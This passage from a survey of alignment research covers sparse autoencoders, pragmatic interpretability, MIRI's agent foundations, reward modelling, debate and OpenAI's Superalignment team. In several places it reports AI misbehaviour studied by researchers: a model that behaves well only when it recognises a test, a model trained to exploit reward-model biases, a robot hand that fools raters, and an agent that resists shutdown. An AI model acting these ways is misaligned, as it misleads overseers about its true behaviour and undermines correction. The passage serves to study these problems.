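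The AxBench result therefore holds for typical features, but the reply shows that the best ones can do much better. The comparison with LoRA is unequal because the LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts. Prompting also improved with the new topics, which suggests that they were easier. The selection method needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they can be trained without it. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that comparing SAEs with prompting is somewhat unfair because developers train models to follow prompts. That is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs as a scientific tool, but it won't persuade anyone who just wants to control a model.

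SAE designs also continued to improve. Smith and colleagues singled out the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, which reduced *feature absorption*, a fault in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. They could not tell which of the remaining faults were fundamental and which were fixable.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse engineering of networks as the main goal of its interpretability work and adopted what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They develop a more complicated method only if the simple ones fail.

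Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind points out that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and that SAEs did not improve on it.

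The DeepMind team was also critical of its own work in 2024. It had judged SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, and felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation understandable. It learned far more from tests on practical tasks. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a "big convert" to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

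*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the pragmatic approach. It presents basic interpretability research as a slow bet with benefits that nobody can specify in advance, and concedes that such a bet is hard to defend when safety seems urgent. DeepMind's own example shows one danger of relying on stand-in tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss real deception.

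### A rival that writes in words

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced another way to interpret activations without labelled examples. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses and rebuilds an activation, but it uses ordinary text instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of |h − ĥ|². The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

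Kantamneni, who had led one of the SAE re-tests, was a joint first author. The work also included a test of discovery, a use that the 2025 comparisons had largely left out. Other researchers had secretly trained the target model to exploit supposed biases in the reward model that scores its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the underlying cause of this odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do so without seeing any of the target's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. SAE features identified individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

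This is evidence against SAEs on a task they were meant for, but the comparison was uneven. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target model, so it already contained traces of what the target had learned, while the SAE was trained only on generic data. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target. The new method also has a serious weakness, because its descriptions often include false details about the text.

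Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE features to check those descriptions. In one case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and SAE features for numbers ending in 91 and 92 supported this. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs and related tools had taught it a great deal, although people still had to interpret their output. Ten days later Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced more SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, alongside the new method. Work on SAEs was therefore still active in mid-2026, and other methods had not fully replaced them.

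### Who left first

Arb Research's 2025 survey lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the agenda that includes SAEs, compared with 33 on reverse engineering and three on pragmatic interpretability. Sparse coding had about five times as many outputs as the survey's median entry, in the same year that DeepMind made it a lower priority. The number of interpretability papers was still rising.

This supports, with some reservations, the view that a leading team moved away from SAEs before most other researchers. Projects that began during the boom of 2024 would still have produced papers in 2025. The count for pragmatic interpretability is low partly because the label was new, and one of its three outputs is DeepMind's statement of the approach. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts the number of full-time researchers at 30–60, far more than one would expect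 from three outputs. Anthropic, the other leading team, was still using SAEs in 2026, and DeepMind had not given them up completely.

DeepMind thought that more researchers were already working on sparse autoencoders than the results justified. FAR.AI thought the same about the standard defences against adversarial examples.

The re-tests of SAEs also came sooner than those of the machine learning methods.

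| Method | Start of the growth | First broad re-test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 2014 | November 2017 | 3 to 4 years |
| Neural architecture search | November 2016 | February 2019 | 2 years 3 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | January 2025 | 1 year 3 months |

The table counts each method's delay from the work that made it popular, and by that measure SAEs had the shortest delay. However, researchers had applied related methods to language in 2018 and 2021, and counting from 2021 would make the delay for SAEs about as long as that for GANs.

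The delay was short partly because all three re-tests used Gemma Scope, so nobody had to train a full set of SAEs first. Lucic and colleagues had to train every GAN they compared. AI research as a whole had also sped up by 2024, so one short delay is little evidence that alignment researchers are quicker to check their methods.

The two fields differed more clearly in how they responded to the re-tests. Work on GANs and architecture search continued with no visible drop, but some of the people who had developed SAEs announced a change of direction within about two months of AxBench. They published their negative results as an informal post because they did not think the results suited a paper. Alignment researchers had somewhere to publish a negative result, unlike the teams Carlini described that broke their own adversarial defences.

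## Agent foundations, reward modelling and scalable oversight: three ways an agenda left view

Google DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than simpler methods in shared tests. Three older alignment agendas became less visible without any such result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main sponsor of agent foundations, decided the work was going too slowly. Reward modelling succeeded, and companies now use it so widely that few people still call it safety research. OpenAI closed the most prominent team working on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors, after ten months.

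### What agent foundations tries to prove

Researchers in agent foundations study idealised agents mathematically, without assuming that the agents are neural networks. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes an early result of this kind, about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, and its designers have to choose how much utility it gets from being shut down.

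Suppose a cautious plan always gives a utility of 10, while a risky plan gives 20 half the time and 0 otherwise.

- If shutdown is worth 2, the agent resists anyone who tries to press the button.
- If shutdown is worth 30, the agent tries to make people press it straight away.
- If shutdown is worth 10, the agent is indifferent between the cautious plan and the button. It then takes the risky plan and forces a shutdown whenever the plan goes badly. On average it gets ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15, which beats the 10 from caution.

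No value gives the designers what they want. The argument doesn't rely on experiments and applies to every agent that maximises expected utility. It doesn't show that real AI systems will be such agents, and Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave this way.

Another standard problem, known as *tiling agents*, is to determine when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a smarter successor will preserve properties such as safety. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, sees this as a question of trust. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he explains that an agent can't predict in detail what something smarter than itself will do, so it has to rely on general principles such as an understanding of the other's goals.

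Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in the risks of AI, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and published its first technical agenda in 2014.

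### The programme that "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that its most ambitious aim was to develop entirely new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. MIRI could therefore use good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

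Outsiders had little chance to judge this work because MIRI kept most new results private by default. Soares worried that insights about alignment might also speed up AI capabilities, and reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody would publish their ideas. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty convincing donors.

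The goal was also hard to measure. Soares called it "deconfusion", roughly the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example of success was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. A few years earlier, no one could write down any theory of how to do that. Soares conceded that people had to recognise such progress mainly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He was still optimistic, saying that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

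In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He was much clearer about the pace. He wrote that the "field of AI alignment is working under a deadline", and thought it better to abandon work that went too slowly for something with a real chance of finishing in time. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved to different experiments.

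MIRI was scaling back the programme it had started in 2017, but its older theoretical work on agent foundations continued. The public work from 2020 that MIRI found most interesting was theoretical. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming in advance where the agent ends and the world begins. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism was a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false.

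MIRI kept the technical details of its 2017 programme private, so nobody outside could examine it the way Gu and colleagues examined capsule networks, removing one component at a time to find what was wrong. Soares's three possible explanations therefore remain about as open as they were in 2020.

### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. Its new chief executive then wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

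Two changes of mind led to this. MIRI's leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings than they had thought possible. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as people, would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6.

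MIRI published a dissent alongside the new strategy. Its author, a member of MIRI, thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and wanted the organisation to develop theory and experiments that could support safety standards.

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave and work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic about its work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI called the team's past research "stellar". It had considered hosting the team as a separate group with its own restricted funding but decided against it.

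MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, yet it dropped research on problems that someone would need to solve during one. This surprised a reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), who objected that the point of a pause is to use the extra time. The objection is strong, but MIRI's decision makes more sense if its leaders doubted they would get the pause. The strategy update did call such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than any other plan MIRI knew of.

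The research has continued without MIRI. Demski kept working on tiling agents and asked for donations while looking for longer-term funding. The 2025 survey by Arb Research has separate entries for agent foundations, tiling agents, natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts and whether those concepts translate between minds) and the learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both people and the AI systems they want). The four entries have 10, 4, 10 and 6 outputs respectively, 30 in all, compared with 44 for sparse coding alone.

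Agent foundations is still an active agenda, though it is small and has lost its main sponsor. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a third conference on the subject, planned for March 2026 with about 35 people. Kosoy released a new paper a month after the planned conference date, according to a topic page called *Agent Foundations*.

### Reward modelling becomes standard practice

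A programmer who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip has to write a formula that rewards backflips and nothing else, which is surprisingly hard. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the system could learn the reward from people's choices instead. Their method runs as a loop:

1. The system, or *agent*, tries to act in its environment, and the software records short clips of what it does.
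2. A person watches two clips and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model.
5. The improved agent produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

For step 3, let R₁ and R₂ be the total scores that the reward model gives to the two clips. The model turns them into a probability that the person prefers clip 1:

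P(1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training minimises −log P for the clip the person chose. If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1, the model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so a disagreement leads to a larger correction. The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 such comparisons.

The same procedure works for language models if people compare written answers instead of clips. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it was using this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to teach models to follow instructions. A later technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

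The counts below come from the same 2026 dataset as the earlier counts of interpretability papers. The search covered RLHF, reward models, DPO and preference optimisation. The last column compares the result with the safety corpus.

| Year | Papers matching the reward modelling search | For every 100 papers in the safety corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 7 |
| 2022 | 43 | 10 |
| 2023 | 275 | 31 |
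| 2024 | 1,010 | 46 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 47 |

The count grew 71-fold in four years, but this exaggerates the growth in research because some of the search terms are new. DPO, for example, dates from 2023. The last two rows are less affected by this problem, and in them the topic grew only about as fast as the safety corpus. As with interpretability, the last column is not a true share.

The same dataset has no event for reward modelling after 2017. Companies needed the method to sell useful chatbots, so researchers who made reward models cheaper or more accurate no longer had to justify their work by pointing to future risks. Arb Research lists most of the industry as funders of this kind of training. Work on reward models is now ordinary machine learning, so a historian of safety research has little reason to record each improvement.

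Deep learning was absorbed differently from reward modelling. Authors stopped using "deep learning" as a keyword while the method was in general use. Reward modelling's phrases spread, but their link to safety weakened. A list of alignment agendas might therefore show reward modelling ending, even though a count of machine learning papers would show a boom.

Once it was part of machine learning, the method also faced the usual competition for attention there, from newer training methods such as GRPO.

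Researchers mostly didn't give up reward modelling, so nobody published an explanation for abandoning it. But its developers did explain why it would not be enough. A reward model learns what people approve of, which is a poor guide when they can't tell good work from bad. In one of OpenAI's early tests, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so people watching thought it had succeeded.

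### Amplification and debate

Researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways around this limit in 2018. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The model then trains to produce the person's final answer directly. In the next round, the copies are more capable, so the person can answer harder questions.

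If each question splits into three, a model that has been through five rounds stands in for a tree of 3⁵, or 243, small questions. No person has to understand the whole tree. But errors can build up. If each of the 243 answers is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is only about 9%. Amplification therefore depends on people finding ways to split questions so that mistakes become visible and cancel out. The first experiments used toy problems with known solutions and replaced the person with a simple program.

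In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which one won. This might help when, for example, one system gives a total for 1,024 numbers and the judge has time to check only one of the numbers.

1. The first system states the sum of each half of the list. The judge can easily see whether the two add up to the claimed total.
2. If the total is false, at least one of the two halves must be false too. The opponent picks that half.
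3. The first system splits the disputed half again, and the opponent picks again.
4. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up.

An honest opponent can always expose a false total in this way. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate, proved a general version of the idea. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions that have short, checkable proofs. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle what mathematicians believe is a far larger class of questions.

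They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. Real disputes are harder because people can misjudge evidence and many questions don't break down as neatly as a sum.

### The Superalignment team

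OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 reward modelling paper. The team's goal was to solve alignment for superhuman AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI said the team was needed because human feedback had a limit, since people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

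The team could not experiment on superhuman systems, so it used a stand-in, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor and a large one in the role of the superhuman AI. The large model trained on the small one's error-prone labels. The team then measured how much of the large model's ability survived:

gap recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

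Each term is a score on the same task. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, the gap recovered is 0.5. In December 2023 the team reported that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, could do nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to the one the team cared about.

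OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months into its planned 48, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. MIRI noted at the time Leike's complaint that the team had struggled to get computing power. Leike also wrote in his resignation announcement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a month before Sutskever and Leike, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at the company were still there in August 2024.

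These accounts come from people who left unhappy. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, but Arb Research found no named successor to the team when it surveyed OpenAI's safety teams in late 2025.

The evidence suggests that the sponsor failed before the idea had a proper test. Leike complained about resources and priorities, but he did not report that amplification, debate or weak supervision couldn't work. The research also continued elsewhere. Arb Research lists debate and the supervision of strong models by weaker ones as separate agendas, and lists Leike among Anthropic's staff. A June 2026 study tested a lie detector meant to help people compare a model's answers. Undetected deception became rarer as the models grew, provided the detector had been trained on similar material.

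None of this shows that the idea is sound. Even the 2025 survey's case for debate describes the help that debate might give supervisors as "probably not sufficient" for safety. If OpenAI had supplied the promised computing power for four years, the team might still have failed, but researchers would have learned more from that failure than from the closure.

### Reasons with and without a test

Researchers left machine learning topics for reasons that other people could mostly check.

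| Research | Main reason it lost ground | What could have shown it was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Weak results on photographs and in deeper networks | Accuracy on standard images |
| GANs | Diffusion models gave better images and trained more easily | FID, recall and precision |
| Agent foundations at MIRI | Too slow for the time MIRI expected to have | No agreed task |
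| Reward modelling | None, since industry adopted it | People's choices between answers |
| Scalable oversight at OpenAI | OpenAI closed the team after both leaders resigned, Leike over resources and priorities | Judges' accuracy, or the gap recovered from weak labels |

The reason MIRI gave, that it expected to run out of time to finish the work, does not apply to capsule networks, GANs or architecture search. A deadline can end an agenda without any new evidence about the agenda itself.

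A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and that the median forecast is m years. The chance of having at least t years is then

P = 0.5^(t/m)

An agenda that needs another 15 years has a 71% chance of finishing in time if the median forecast is 30 years, and a 31% chance if the median is nine years, as in MIRI's poll. The chance more than halves even though nobody has found a flaw in the agenda's theorems or a better approach to its problems. If forecasts lengthened again, the chance would recover.

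Capsule networks are a closer parallel in machine learning to the Superalignment case. Barham and Isard thought that a lack of suitable hardware had kept people from testing these networks fairly, but the networks had at least been tested fairly on small problems.

### Whether an agenda can lose

Reward modelling had the clearest test. Christiano and colleagues could compare an agent trained on people's choices with one trained on a video game's true score, and a chatbot company can ask users which of two answers they prefer. Scalable oversight also had tasks it could do badly on. But researchers can only score a supervisor when they know the right answer, and the agenda is about cases where they don't.

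Agent foundations could fail in a narrower sense, since a proof can contain an error and every attempt to solve a problem can fail. MIRI also forecast its own progress. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over the forecasting from Soares, divided the research into five areas and predicted how far each would advance that year. Such forecasts can show that work is going slowly, but not whether solving the problems would make an AI system safer.

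The difficulty came up again when a prospective donor commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, asking which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Sabien thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The evidence for the team's success was its influence on other people's thinking, but capsule networks also had plenty of that kind of influence in 2018.

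If an agenda has no task it can fail, no result can settle whether its supporters should leave or stay. The decision depends on their confidence, their forecasts and their funders. At MIRI, the judgement of Soares and Yudkowsky was enough to end the sponsorship of a whole team. Such an agenda will probably end because its supporters gradually leave or lose their funding, not because it is refuted. A later researcher can then resume it without having to account for any experimental evidence against it.

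### The case for judging theory slowly

Some researchers think it would be wrong to demand a task of the usual kind. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, has been asked what experiments he plans and finds it hard to imagine how any would help. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares the subject to the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what computers could and couldn't do by reasoning, and Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the difficulties on the way. The powerful agents that Altair wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous.

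In a long reply to Altair's post, a critic disputes the comparison, arguing that we remember the theory of computation because it worked and forget the much larger number of elegant theories that turned out to describe nothing. The critic adds that people and current AI models are both partly agents, and that the models are cheap to experiment on. A theory of agency that didn't apply to either would, in the critic's view, be hard to trust when the first dangerous system arrived. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few successes of pure thought, such as Einstein's work on relativity, have made up for many failures. The critic agreed that thought experiments are valuable but said those theories were accepted only after scientists had checked them against observations.

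Soares had made a related case for patience in 2018. He argued that Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations, and that most scientists of the time lost nothing by waiting for Maxwell. This is a fair argument against expecting early usefulness, but it gives less support to theory without experiments, because Faraday's notes came from a laboratory, where his ideas could turn out to be wrong. Demski, who had seen MIRI's private research from inside, thought it was slowed down considerably by the lack of feedback that public work gets.

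Neural networks are a better example for defenders of long-term research, since anyone who judged them by their results in 2005 would have given up too early. That history is a reason to keep a few people working on unfashionable subjects, but it doesn't show which subjects to choose.

More recently, Nesov (2025) accepted the deadline but denied that it counts against theory. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, he points out that AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves, and people could then hand over an agenda they had no hope of finishing. The more clearly people had worked out its problems, the better they could direct the AI systems and the less they would have to rely on the systems' own judgement about what to study. In the model above, the 15 years might shrink to a few.

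Commenters raised several objections to this. Time spent on theory takes away from work on methods for current models, and one commenter guessed that short AI timelines still make long-term research about ten times less valuable. If the theory is misguided, handing it to AI systems could entrench the mistake. Those systems might also not be trustworthy enough to do the work. And whoever controls the computing power would have to want the research done, which gives theorists a reason to convince outsiders now.

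The last two difficulties make checking more important, since people would need a way to tell whether an AI system had completed the theory or only produced something that looked complete. A proof can settle this for theorems. Whether the definitions in the theorems match real agents is a separate question, on which some agent foundations researchers disagree with Altair. One describes the aim as a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

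## What makes researchers move: incentives, hardware, money and newcomers

The reasons people gave for leaving capsule networks or agent foundations come from a few well-documented cases. Publication records cover far more researchers, but they show only what people did, so the reasons have to be inferred.

### How often scientists change topic

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They had records for 236,884 scientists and concentrated on the 3,420 who had published at least 50 papers there. They measured switching as follows:

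1. Take all of one scientist's papers and link any two that cite at least one work in common.
2. Find clusters of papers with many links to each other and few to the rest. Treat each cluster of three or more papers as a topic.
3. Put the papers in order of publication and calculate how often one paper belongs to a different topic from the paper before it.

Scientists typically worked on about four topics, and half of them published over 70% of their papers in their three largest topics. Those who started their careers in the 1970s worked on about as many topics as those who started in the 1940s, but switched between them more often. The increase in switching disappeared when Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of each scientist's papers, so the growing number of papers can't explain it. Computer science data gave similar results.

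Scientists can switch topics more often without abandoning them sooner. Suppose a scientist writes five papers on topic A and five on topic B. If all the A papers come first, there is one switch in nine steps, or 11%. If the topics alternate, there are nine switches, or 100%, and the scientist works on both topics until the end. Zeng and colleagues found that later physicists were closer to alternating. They also fitted a model in which a scientist sometimes goes back to a random earlier paper and starts the next one from there. The most common estimate for the chance of going back was about 60%, so a scientist who seems to have left a topic may still return to it.

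Switching was associated with lower rewards, especially for young scientists. The most productive 10% switched less than average during roughly the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. Scientists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Zeng and colleagues concluded that funders should encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics. But they also noted that someone may switch often because their first area was too hard to produce anything in. In that case, the low output came before the switching.

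In *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues described a related effect, the "pivot penalty", in which scientists' new work has less impact the further they move from their past work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praised the data but said the study neglected the benefits of pivoting. It also suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis. That last point matters for machine learning because someone who moves from GANs to diffusion models still follows and publishes at the same conferences, so a measure based on publication venues would probably detect hardly any move. The penalty may therefore be more informative about a physicist who enters alignment than about an alignment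 researcher who changes agenda.

The chance that a scholar starts on a new topic also rises with the number of earlier collaborators, and it is higher for those who work with productive, highly cited authors. In a small field such as alignment, a few prominent researchers could therefore redirect many others.

### Shares can change when nobody moves

In a growing field, newcomers' choices can explain much of what looks like researchers switching topics. For example, a field might start with 100 researchers, 40 of them on one topic. Nobody leaves, the field grows by 30% a year (about as fast as the number of papers at the machine learning conferences), and one newcomer in ten chooses the topic. After four years, 59 people work on it, but its share of researchers has dropped from 40% to 21%.

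These figures use growth in papers to measure growth in people, so they overstate the effect where each researcher also writes more papers. Even so, newcomers' choices may matter more than changes of mind among people already in the field. Hardware, benchmarks and money influence both groups.

### The hardware lottery

A research idea wins the *hardware lottery* if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker (2020) introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery* and applied it to the long neglect of neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks until decades later.

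In Hooker's account, ordinary processors held neural networks back. They handle complicated instructions well but work through them largely one at a time, moving data to and from memory. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many simple calculations and done at once. GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation, were good at this, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

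Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited hand-written logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Good tools for deep networks only began to appear in the 2000s.

The timing supports this explanation. Work on neural network design began to recover at NeurIPS around 2010, after the first GPU experiments. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning, because AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image recognition contest, appeared at NeurIPS that December. But AlexNet also needed ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs, so hardware was probably necessary but not sufficient. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

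Hardware explains much less about rivals that run on the same chips. Diffusion models overtook GANs even though GANs produce images much faster. Hardware also can't explain why one GAN loss replaced another, or why linear probes beat sparse autoencoders. It seems to give some families of methods an advantage over others, as it did neural networks over symbolic AI, but to have little influence on turnover within a family. Capsule networks are an intermediate case because their unusual operations ran slowly and their design had other faults.

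Chip economics make it harder for a new family of methods to get started. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to produce, and specialised hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A manufacturer therefore has to expect demand to last at least five or six years from the start of design. If a method has a 70% chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting that long is only 12–17%. Manufacturers will sensibly design for operations that are already common, which gives researchers another reason to use them.

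Access to computing power may also influence which topics researchers choose. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compared institutions' hardware with their papers on foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total computing speed correlated more strongly, although some institutions with little computing power also produced highly cited papers. It is unclear which causes which, because successful groups can afford better machines.

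*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that, among language papers, those on topics close to large models, such as language-model agents and models that write code, reported the most GPU capacity. Most of the overall increase in capacity came from newer chips and medium-sized groups of GPUs, rather than from the field as a whole moving to very large clusters. A researcher with modest equipment can therefore still work on many topics, though the most popular ones are harder to enter.

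### Benchmarks and reviewers

Benchmarks are shared tests that give every method a score. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study, describes how researchers in natural language processing came to depend on them. Senior researchers remembered a small community, centred on a few American institutions, where everyone knew each other. DARPA, the US defence research agency, supplied "patient money" without asking for specific results, and people judged demonstrations by how impressive they looked. Benchmarks took hold in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the community grew rapidly and statistical methods replaced hand-written rules. Some interviewees thought the new methods had brought benchmarks with them, while others thought the field had become too large to coordinate through personal contacts.

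Koch and Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarks narrowed AI research. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they noted that several approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They partly blamed benchmarks, which suit deep learning because more data and computing power reliably raise its scores. If high-status publication requires a record score, they wrote, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

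Shared benchmarks can explain why new methods displace old ones quickly in machine learning, since everyone sees the same scores at the same time. The claim that benchmarks protect established methods has less support. Neural networks came back from years of neglect because of a benchmark result in which they outscored support vector machines, the established method at the time.

Benchmarks can also keep a topic going when progress has nearly stopped. In architecture search, researchers could still report gains that were no larger than the variation between training runs. By contrast, a leading team working on sparse autoencoders changed its priorities soon after good practical tests of the method appeared.

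Reviewers may also influence when researchers change topics. Carlini's description of defences against adversarial examples suggests that a team can publish a defence it has tested weakly, but has nothing to publish if it breaks the defence itself. A new design is also easier to present as a contribution than a careful repeat of an old experiment. These pressures help explain why a popular topic produces so many variants, but they are much less useful for predicting which topic researchers will leave next, because reviewers want novelty in every topic.

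### Who pays for alignment research

Alignment has depended more on a few donors than machine learning has. The 2026 dataset used for the earlier paper counts also lists 79 grants worth $764 million.

| Period | Grants listed |
|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | Almost none |
| 2014–2019 | $128 million |
| 2020–2021 | $59 million |
| 2022–2023 | $242 million |
| 2024 to mid-2026 | $335 million |

The list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reported spending $82 million on technical safety in 2021 alone, more than the list shows for all funders in 2020 and 2021. Judging by its annual totals, Open Philanthropy was the dominant donor until about 2023. A single decision could make up most of a year's total, as in 2017, when $30 million of its $43 million went to OpenAI.

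The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, briefly looked like a second major donor. It announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022. The compiler could trace $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety, 12% of the announced amount, and cites an estimated total of $32 million. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and some recipients had to return money.

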